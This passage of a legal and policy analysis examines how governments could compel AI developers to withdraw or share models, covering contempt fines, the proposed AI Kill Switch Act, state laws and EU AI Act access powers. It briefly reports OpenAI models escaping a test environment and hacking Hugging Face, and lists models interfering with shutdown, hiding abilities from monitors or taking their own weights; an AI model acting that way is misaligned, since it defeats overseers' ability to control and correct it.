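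The developer could still receive an is-informed letter. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. He was in effect using export-control penalties as a reason to comply with a request that carried no penalties of its own.

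OpenAI had already complied with a similar government request on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners while Fable 5 was still offline. The administration approved a broad release in early July. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused, but it never said that it feared an export-control letter, and it may have had other reasons to cooperate.

Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis for Lawfare. The administration had finished the framework in early August but not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers in it could still share models with foreign governments. Conner had made the argument about penalties in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created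 a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration. Conner argued there that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every developer that considers refusing a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

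The threat works better when the review costs the developer less. If a developer would earn $20 million a day from a new model and the review delayed its release by 30 days, cooperating would cost $600 million. A nineteen-day shutdown would cost $380 million, so a developer that expected nothing worse might skip the review. But if officials can examine the model while the developer finishes its own testing, the review costs little, and even a small chance of a shutdown is enough to make it worthwhile. A developer also cannot count on a shutdown ending after nineteen days, since Lutnick set no limit in his letter.

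The threat of penalties gives companies less reason to cooperate if cooperating doesn't protect them. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and, according to its side, had received approval, but it still got the letter three days later. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with the government's model testers if doing so can lead to enforcement against them. It proposes that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model, and that emergency orders expire after thirty days unless officials produce new evidence.

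The administration has since put more emphasis on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, which Trump described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). BIS kept its power to send is-informed letters after the accord.

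## Injunctions and contempt of court

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and disobeying one is contempt of court. A judge can keep raising a daily fine on a company that disobeys until it complies, or jail the executives responsible. These fines have no fixed upper limit, unlike those in US export-control and defence production law.

### From an ignored order to a contempt finding

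Agencies generally cannot punish contempt themselves, so the government first has to get a court to back the agency's order. If a developer ignores an order to withdraw a model, the Justice Department can ask a federal district court for an injunction under a statute that allows one, such as the Defense Production Act. The developer can argue that the agency had no power to issue the order.

If the government cannot wait for a hearing, it asks for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one the same day, even without hearing from the developer, if serious harm would otherwise occur before the developer could be heard. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. During that time the judge usually holds a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. To get the injunction, the government normally has to show that it will probably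 win, that it would otherwise suffer harm a court could not repair later, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it.

An injunction can bind more people than the agency's order did. Under the federal rules of procedure, it covers the company's officers and employees who know about it, and anyone else who knowingly helps them defy it. A cloud provider that kept hosting the model after reading the injunction could therefore be in contempt too.

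An injunction also weakens one of the company's defences. A company that ignores an agency's order can often avoid a penalty by showing later that the order was unlawful, but this usually doesn't protect it from criminal contempt if it ignores an injunction, even one that an appeals court later overturns. The company must obey the injunction while it appeals, unless a court grants a stay.

If the model stays online, the government files a contempt motion and the judge holds another hearing. For civil contempt, the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company disobeyed a specific and definite order and did not take all reasonable steps to comply. It does not have to prove intent, and a company's sincere but unreasonable belief that it was obeying is generally no defence.

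The judge can then impose a daily fine. If that fails, the judge can jail the people who control the company's decision, because the Supreme Court held in *Wilson v. United States* (1911) that an order to a corporation is in effect an order to those who run it. A chief executive who refused to take the model offline could stay in jail until the company did so. Judges rarely jail executives of large companies for contempt.

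### Civil and criminal contempt

A judge can impose civil contempt sanctions after an ordinary hearing, but serious criminal contempt requires something close to a full criminal trial. The government can therefore get a civil sanction much faster.

| | Civil contempt | Criminal contempt |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make the company obey, or to compensate someone it harmed by disobeying | To punish past disobedience |
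| Typical sanction | A daily fine, or jail until the company complies | A fixed fine or prison term |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Jury | No | Yes, if the penalty is serious |
| If the company obeys later | The sanction stops growing, or the prisoner goes free | The penalty stands |
| If an appeals court overturns the injunction | The sanction usually falls too | The penalty usually stands |

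In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court approved both kinds of sanction for a single act of defiance. The government had seized the country's coal mines in 1946 and was running them when the union's president, John L. Lewis, gave notice that the union was ending its labour agreement. A federal judge ordered the union to suspend the notice. The miners walked out anyway, and the judge fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000.

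The Court kept $700,000 of the union's fine as a criminal penalty. It made the other $2.8 million a civil sanction, which the union would owe only if it failed to withdraw the notice and tell its members within five days. The Court also held that the union had to obey the judge's temporary order even if the judge turned out to have no power to issue it.

A later strike showed the limits of civil fines. In 1989, a Virginia judge ordered the same union to stop blocking mine entrances, throwing objects at company employees and damaging vehicles' tyres. After finding 72 violations, the judge announced fines of $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. The judge later found more than 400 further violations, and the fines totalled over $64 million, of which about $52 million was payable to the state and two counties. There was no jury because the judge regarded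 the fines as civil.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (Blackmun, 1994) that the $52 million was a criminal penalty and that the union had a right to a jury. Announcing the fines in advance did not make them civil, since every criminal statute also announces its penalties. Once the judge imposed a fine, the union could do nothing to cancel it. The judge was also enforcing what amounted to a code of conduct across much of the state, and the many disputed facts called for a neutral factfinder.

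By contrast, Blackmun likened a daily fine for failing to carry out a court's command to jailing someone until they comply. The government therefore has a reason to ask a judge for an order that an AI company can satisfy with a single act, such as giving named officials access to a model by Friday, and to enforce it with a daily fine. An order never to let foreign nationals use a model would be harder to enforce without a jury. The company might breach it thousands of times, each breach would need proof, and a fine for each would closely resemble the Virginia judge's fines.

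An order's wording alone does not determine whether a daily fine suits it. Blackmun pointed out that a judge could phrase the same command as "do not strike" or "continue working". An order to take a model offline should suit a daily fine however it is worded, because the company can end its disobedience at a definite moment and anyone can check whether it has.

### Yahoo and the fine that doubled every week

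In 2007, Congress let the US government demand the communications of foreigners abroad from internet companies without a warrant for each person. Yahoo thought this was unconstitutional and refused. The government took Yahoo to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, and on 25 April 2008 the court ordered the company to comply. Yahoo asked for a stay while it appealed.

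In response, the Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008) requested a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling each week. The fine would apply if the court refused the stay and Yahoo did not begin to comply within 24 hours.

At the minimum rate, Yahoo would have owed 7 × $250,000 = $1.75 million for the first week, $3.5 million for the second and $7 million for the third. The total after n weeks, S, is

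S = $1.75 million × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1)).

Doubling both sides gives the same series moved along by one term. Subtracting the original series from the doubled one cancels everything except the last term of the new series and the first term of the old one, which leaves

S = $1.75 million × (2^n − 1).

| Weeks of disobedience | Daily fine in the last week | Total owed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2 million | $26.25 million |
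| 8 | $32 million | $446 million |
| 12 | $512 million | $7.17 billion |

After twelve weeks, the total would have been about $7.2 billion, almost exactly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. The Washington Post calculated that the total after a year would have been $7.9 sextillion, which matches the formula's result for 52 weeks. No court could collect such a sum, but the projected fines for just a couple of months were enough for Yahoo to see that it could not afford to hold out.

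Yahoo began handing over data under the threat of contempt, so the fine never started. It then lost its appeal. The threat probably mattered, but Yahoo had also lost in court and failed to get a stay, and many companies would comply at that point even without the threat of a fine. According to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, the government got the court's permission to show other technology companies documents from the case, to persuade them to hand over data too.

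The Washington Post pointed out that securities law would have required Yahoo to tell shareholders about a large fine, but the court had classified the case. The secrecy also meant that Yahoo could not appeal to the public in the way Anthropic did when it criticised the June 2026 order on the evening it obeyed. The documents became public only in 2014.

### How escalation overcomes a fixed cap

A fixed daily penalty has the same weakness as a capped fine, because a large enough gain outweighs it. If Anthropic preserved $185 million of revenue a day by defying an order to shut down all its models, a penalty of $20 million a day would never change its decision. This comparison ignores the cost of running the models.

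A doubling fine eventually outweighs any constant gain. If disobedience is worth g a day and the chance of having to pay is p, the expected fine for a day in week k exceeds the gain when

p × $250,000 × 2^(k−1) > g.

If the company gains $185 million a day and is certain to pay, the expected fine overtakes the gain in week 11, when the fine reaches $256 million a day. If the chance of payment is only 25%, this happens in week 13. Each halving of the chance adds only one week, so good lawyers help the company much less than they would against a single fine. The chance of payment should also be higher than usual, because the judge already has the company in court and can see whether it has obeyed.

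But ten weeks is a long time to keep a dangerous model online. The company would preserve about $13 billion of revenue and owe about $1.8 billion in fines, so it could profit from disobeying for that long and then giving in. The judge can prevent this by setting a higher initial fine. A fine of $200 million a day would exceed the gain from the first day if the company were sure to pay it, and doubling would make up for any error in the judge's estimate.

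The starting fine should therefore depend on what the company gains by disobeying. In the *United Mine Workers* case, the Supreme Court told judges to consider the harm that continued disobedience threatens, how well a sanction is likely to work, and the defendant's financial resources. Those factors let a judge fine a large AI company far more than a start-up. The Constitution may limit how large the total can grow.

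### Apple's contempt in the Epic case

Yahoo openly refused an order whose meaning was clear. It is harder to enforce an injunction against a company that says it has complied.

Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple won on most claims, but in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered it to stop prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways to pay. The injunction took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals failed.

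Apple allowed the links but charged developers a 27% commission on purchases made through them within seven days, compared with its usual 30% inside the App Store. On a $10 purchase, a developer would save 30 cents in commission by using a link but pay more than that to process the payment. Apple knew this, according to the appeals court's opinion, which Apple (2026) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. The company had also studied how much inconvenience would make links unprofitable for developers. It banned visible buttons and showed customers a full warning, which employees had discussed making "scarier", before they left the app.

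In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in civil contempt. She permanently banned commissions on purchases made through links, removed most of Apple's restrictions on those links, and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. She did not impose a daily fine, but losing the commission may have been a stronger incentive because Apple had been trying to protect that income.

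The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but reversed the permanent ban on commissions. It reasoned that the injunction had prohibited only commissions high enough to stop developers from using links, so Apple had to be able to end its contempt by charging a reasonable one. Because Apple could never end the ban, it looked more like a criminal punishment, which would have required criminal procedures. A ban that lasted only until the judge approved a reasonable commission would have been civil.

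The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction whose text does not mention the conduct (Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). It will hear arguments on 11 January 2027, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. Engadget's *The Supreme Court will hear an appeal in the long-running case* (2026) reports that a ruling is expected by June.

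The case continues before Gonzalez Rogers. Apple was charging no commission on these purchases when it asked the Supreme Court in August to halt her proceedings, according to its *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026). The Court refused, and Apple proposed commissions of 5% to 15%, according to ETV Bharat's *Epic's App Store Battles Continue As Google Faces New Order* (2026).

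### Vague orders and slow hearings

Apple mainly argues that it lacked fair warning. The injunction did not mention commissions, and Apple thinks a judge should be able to punish only what an order clearly prohibits. This argument has some force in civil contempt, because the same judge writes the order, decides whether the company broke it and chooses the sanction, without a jury.

The appeals court replied that a purely literal reading would let a company move from one evasive plan to the next and force the judge to write a new injunction each time. Epic told the Supreme Court that this would become "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Atkins 2026, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The Justice Department argued that the lower courts were wrong to find contempt over the 27% commission but right about some of the other restrictions, such as the ban on visible buttons. The department often asks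 judges to enforce injunctions but also defends federal agencies against them, which may help explain why it did not side fully with Epic.

A ruling for Apple would make the wording of orders to AI companies more important. To stop a developer from re-releasing a banned model under a new name, the government could ask for an injunction that also covers any model built from the same weights, or any model that can perform a specified task. The second, broader version would be harder to evade but also harder to apply, because the parties could argue over whether a new model can do the task.

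Hearings can take longer than the government can wait. Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt more than fifteen months after the injunction took effect, and Apple kept its 27% commission throughout that time. She heard witnesses for six days in May 2024, ordered Apple to produce its internal documents, dealt with its claims that many were confidential legal advice, and heard witnesses for three more days in February 2025.

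The dispute over documents has since resumed. In November 2026, Epic complained that Apple had handed over 632 documents about its proposed commissions and withheld more than 122,000, and asked for a daily penalty until Apple produced the rest, according to TecnoAndroid's *Epic Games accusa Apple di trattenere 122.000 documenti*. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to hand over a sample of 3,200 (Atkins, 2026, *Apple Must Hand Over More Docs In Antitrust Fight With Epic*). The deadline is 8 December (Levytam, 2026, *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games*).

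Judges can move much faster when they can see the problem for themselves. In August 2026, Epic demonstrated live in court how many steps it took to install a rival app store on an Android phone. Judge James Donato ordered Google to remove the unnecessary steps within a week, ETV Bharat reported. It is just as easy to show a judge that a model is still online. But a developer that gave officials a weakened version of its model, or a connection too slow for proper testing, could probably delay a contempt finding for much longer than one that openly refused access.

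### When a court will not order a company to write software

Contempt cannot give the government a power it lacks, because a judge must first find a legal basis for the injunction. Apple's disputes with the FBI over locked iPhones show how this requirement can stop a case before fines become an issue.

In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino mass shooters. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without the protections against guessing the passcode. It estimated that this would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and argued that the software would endanger other customers if it leaked. The government dropped the case in March after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order.

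Two weeks after the California order, a magistrate judge in a New York drug case refused a similar request. Rozenshtein cites this ruling on the limits of forced retraining. The refusal is more striking because the New York phone ran an older operating system, and Apple could already extract data from it without writing new software.

The two magistrate judges reached opposite results, and neither decision binds other courts. But the decisions suggest that an injunction to retrain a model, like an order under the Defense Production Act, would be hard to get. It would also be hard to enforce, because a judge would struggle to tell whether the company's engineers had done their best. If the retrained model performed badly, the company could blame the difficulty of the task.

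Federal procedure lets a judge appoint someone else, at a company's expense, to do what the company has refused to do. This could work for disconnecting servers or copying weights from a known machine. It would work less well for retraining a model, since most of the people who know how to do that work for the company.

### When compliance is impossible

A company that cannot obey an order has a defence to civil contempt, because no fine can make it comply. It has to produce evidence, and judges are often sceptical. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for failing to hand over $2.5 million in a divorce case. He insisted that he had lost the money in bad investments. A judge released him in 2009, without finding that he was telling the truth, because jail no longer had any chance of changing his mind.

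An AI developer could make compliance impossible by deleting the only copies of a model's weights. A daily fine would then serve no purpose, although prosecutors could still charge the people responsible with criminal contempt or obstruction of justice. A developer that had published the weights could remove them from its own website but could not recall the copies other people had downloaded.

### Assets and staff abroad

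A US judge can order a company to act on something it controls in another country, but the order may conflict with the law there or exceed what Congress authorised. In 2014, Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails from a data centre in Ireland. A judge upheld the warrant, and Microsoft was soon held in contempt (Redmond Magazine, 2014). The contempt finding mainly allowed Microsoft to appeal, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not reach emails stored abroad. Settling the question took the government more than four years and a new statute, passed in 2018, that extended such warrants to data stored abroad.

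Fines are weaker still against a company with little money or staff in the country. Courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties, so a US judge could do little to a foreign developer with no American assets whose executives stayed out of the United States.

Escalating fines do little when a court can't collect them, as Google's dispute with Russian broadcasters shows. After YouTube blocked several Russian channels, a Russian court imposed a daily penalty that doubled every week, without a cap. By October 2024 the total had reached about two undecillion roubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros. Google's Russian subsidiary had already filed for bankruptcy in 2022, after the authorities seized its bank account, and most of the parent company's money was beyond the court's reach.

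## Penalties written into AI bills and state laws

Legislators must set penalties in advance for every company a law will cover, whereas a judge can tailor a contempt fine to the company in court. Penalties in recent American bills and state laws on advanced AI range from $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure in New York to $20 million a day for defying a federal shutdown order.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

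The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two main tests for coverage. Developing the AI system must have used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

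The revenue test might not cover a new model, because the $500 million has to come from "such technology". Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. On a strict reading, revenue from Anthropic's older models would not count, and the Homeland Security Secretary could not have ordered Fable 5 off the market in 2026 even if the bill had been law. A court might reject that reading because it would exempt the newest models. The Secretary could also fix the problem when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

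Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The penalty for breaching either duty would be up to $2 million a day.

### What triggers an order

The $20 million penalty would apply only after an emergency order. To issue one, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a covered incident had occurred. A credible risk of one would not be enough. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, serious unintended harm, and a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend,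 such as by getting access to its own weights without permission.

Incidents during structured testing do not count, although the bill followed one that began in a test. Two days before Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both that hack and the June order to Anthropic.

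The bill's text fits neither the OpenAI case nor the Anthropic case well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the hack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts red-teaming but defines it as testing in a "controlled environment", so the sponsors could argue that the exemption ends once a model breaks out. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. In Anthropic's case, officials feared what hackers might do with Fable 5, but the bill would have required an incident that had already happened.

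### Carrying out the order

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require any of the actions that companies must be able to take, but these do not include halting a training run. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried the order out, which the Secretary would then have to verify. Because the company would keep the weights, inspectors would need to make sure that nobody was running the model, but they would not need to prove that every copy was gone.

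The company would have to take these steps "as soon as practicable". Without a fixed deadline, the company and the government could disagree about when the violation began, and each disputed day could increase the penalty by up to $20 million.

The higher penalty covers every duty that follows from an order. A company that switched its model off but lost the operating records could therefore face the same maximum as one that kept the model running. It would probably pay less, because the Secretary must consider how serious the violation was and whether the company acted in good faith. The Secretary must also hold a hearing before imposing any penalty.

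The bill also exempts a violation that is trivial or caused by a technical defect, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a developer shuts down its public app, but a connection that business customers use keeps working for three weeks. The developer would owe nothing if a technical defect caused this, and up to $420 million otherwise.

### Twenty million dollars a day

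The maximum penalty for defying an order for a year is

365 × $20 million = $7.3 billion.

At $20 million a day, a year of penalties would total $7.3 billion, which is 14.6 times the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a company under the bill. A company with exactly $500 million in revenue would owe that much after 25 days. Even if obeying meant giving up all that revenue, the threat of a year of penalties would deter the company as long as it saw more than a 7% chance of paying them.

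A year of fines at the cap of $20 million a day would total $7.3 billion, which is about 21% of Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 and less than 2% of Alphabet's revenue for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $20 million about every two and a half hours. The cap could still deter Anthropic from defying an order about a minor model. If the chance of having to pay were 25%, the expected fine would be $5 million a day, and defying the order would lose money if the model's daily profit were lower than that.

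The same flat amount could therefore ruin the smallest company the bill covers and fail to deter the largest. The Secretary can partly address this by referring a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief". That presumably includes an injunction, which a judge could enforce with fines that rise beyond the cap.

The gap between the two penalties also gives companies a reason to conceal incidents. A company that reports an incident may receive a shutdown order, and a week with all its models offline would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in revenue. Concealing the incident for a year would cost at most $730 million in penalties, and nothing if nobody found out. The Secretary must consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty, but that does not help a company that mainly fears a shutdown. Victims will expose some incidents, as Hugging Face could have done.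 To learn about the rest, officials would depend heavily on employees, and the bill has no whistleblower protections.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If that fails, he will be better placed in the next Congress, where Democrats will control the House and he will chair their caucus. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours podcast presenter Rob Wiblin thinks kill-switch measures might attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, but he is less sure of this than of support for export controls on China.

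### A minimum fine for withholding a model

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would fine developers at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The fine would apply to withholding code, training data or weights, and to releasing a model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme. The duties would begin when a developer took steps to start a training run, so officials could demand an unreleased model.

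The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue. If a developer thought that handing over its weights would put $1 billion at risk, it could refuse for 1,000 days before the minimum fines reached that amount. A higher fine could make refusing less attractive, but the bill does not specify who would set it or which factors they would consider. The bill also leaves unclear whether the fine is civil or criminal. The AI Kill Switch Act is much more specific on procedure, though its cap limits what officials can do.

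Hawley's bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that threshold and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A developer below the threshold could refuse the Energy Department without penalty. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*.

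### State penalties for standing duties

California and New York have enacted penalties, but mainly for companies that fail to publish or report information about their models. Neither state's law gives officials a general power to order a dangerous model offline.

California's SB 53, effective January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish or report, makes a false statement about risk, or doesn't follow its own framework.

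New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report or for making false statements, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. A developer that does not file its disclosures owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is about three minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue.

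| Law or bill | Conduct it penalises | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million a day | In House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lacking a shutdown capability, or not reporting an incident | Up to $2 million a day | In House committee |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Refusing the government weights or other materials, or releasing a model without taking part in testing | At least $1 million a day | In Senate committee |
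| SB 53 | Not publishing or reporting, false statements, or breaking the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Not reporting, or false statements | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 can work a little like an order to withdraw a model. If a developer's published framework promises to withdraw any model above a certain level of risk, keeping such a model online violates the law. But the developer writes the promise, so it can avoid this liability by promising less. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its actual safety policy.

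California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. This requirement was one of the most disputed parts of the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and linked the change partly to pressure from AI companies.

Congress could still override some of these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws stricter than the federal law.

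### Emergency powers over British data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one (*Alex Sobel's amendment*, UK Parliament). They could use the powers in an AI security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as systems that pose a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security.

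The amendment sets out a power to make orders, but its opening provisions set no fine for disobeying them. A data centre that ignored an order would presumably face whatever penalties the new regulations or the rest of the bill provided. Its operator might lose more by obeying than the developer of the dangerous system would, because shutting down a whole building would cut off every customer in it. Operators should therefore be less likely to resist an order aimed at one AI system.

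The government had not backed the proposal by May 2026, according to TechRound. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

### Amodei's proposal to block training

None of these measures expressly lets a government stop a company from training a model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed such a power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay outlining five principles for legislation. The fifth would let the government block a model's training or release if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause and calls the plan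 "an early outline".

Press summaries of the plan describe the power to block but no fine for a company that trains a model anyway. Mowshowitz supports the proposed risk assessments and outside testing but wants to know what would give them "teeth".

In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had been more specific about sanctions, proposing civil penalties for companies that skip required evaluations or fail to report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and a company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic did not suggest a percentage. For a company that released a model with inadequate safeguards, the framework listed fines and a ban on releasing further advanced models until the company fixed the problem.

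A ban on further releases adjusts to a company's size without a formula, because a company with a more valuable next model has more to lose. The ban is also a coercive sanction, but it works only if the company obeys it. Anthropic suggests that the agency could be required to seek these remedies in court, so that a company that released a model anyway would be in contempt.

### The case for and against high daily penalties

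Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act have mostly defended the shutdown power and said little about the size of the penalty. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop a rogue model. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects companies with good controls to win more customers. If Beall is right, companies will build the controls without much threat of a fine, but they may still need that threat to use them when a shutdown would cost them money.

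Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for linking penalties to revenue and for stronger powers to block dangerous models than existing bills contained. Anthropic has some commercial interest in revenue-linked penalties, because a fine of 1% of revenue would cost it about $350 million and Alphabet about $4 billion. Still, the calculations for the AI Kill Switch Act support the argument for linking penalties to revenue.

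Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that companies would do only the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety, and that American developers would fall behind Chinese ones. The first objection is stronger against the bill's standing duties than against an order to shut down a particular model. As for the second objection, the bill's definitions do not exclude foreign companies, but its penalties could be as hard to collect abroad as contempt fines.

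Thierer also thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it, and a high penalty makes such misuse worse. A company that considers an order unlawful would still have to obey while it appealed, or risk up to $3.65 billion in penalties if a ruling took six months. Few companies would take that risk, so a mistaken order could keep a safe model offline for months. The bill sets no expiration date for orders. Anthropic's framework would partly solve this by having emergency measures lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

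Other critics think these measures are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would still depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. The bill requires the company to build and operate the shutdown controls, but gives officials no way to use them if the company refuses.

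## European fines for refusing access to a model

Hawley's bill to fine developers that withhold a model from the US government is still in committee, but the EU already has a similar fine. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has allowed the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for refusing to let officials test a model. The Act does not let the Commission make a developer supply compute. Officials can demand access to the servers that host a model, but only to evaluate it.

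The fine applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. These models can do many tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Developers of the most capable ones have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm from cyberattacks or from loss of control over a model. According to an overview of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's bill.

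### From documents to withdrawal

The Commission's AI Office usually starts with informal talks. If those fail, the Commission can use Article 91 of the Act to demand the technical documents that a developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance.

The AI Office's next step is to order access to the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents were not enough to judge whether it had complied. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The request for access must give reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fine.

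The European Commission clarified how much access officials can demand only in July 2026, when it adopted the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Access can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also ask the developer to switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model.

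As with injunctions, a developer could grant access but make it useless. These rules partly address that problem. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and the developer must remove any technical constraint that would seriously hinder the evaluation. Officials would still have to notice if the developer gave them a weakened model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

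The July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if evidence appears to show an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer could contest this power, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and the Act authorised the Commission only to fill in procedural details. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a developer for ignoring an interim measure, since Article 101 refers only to measures under Article 93 and breaches of the Act.

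### Which refusals lead to a fine

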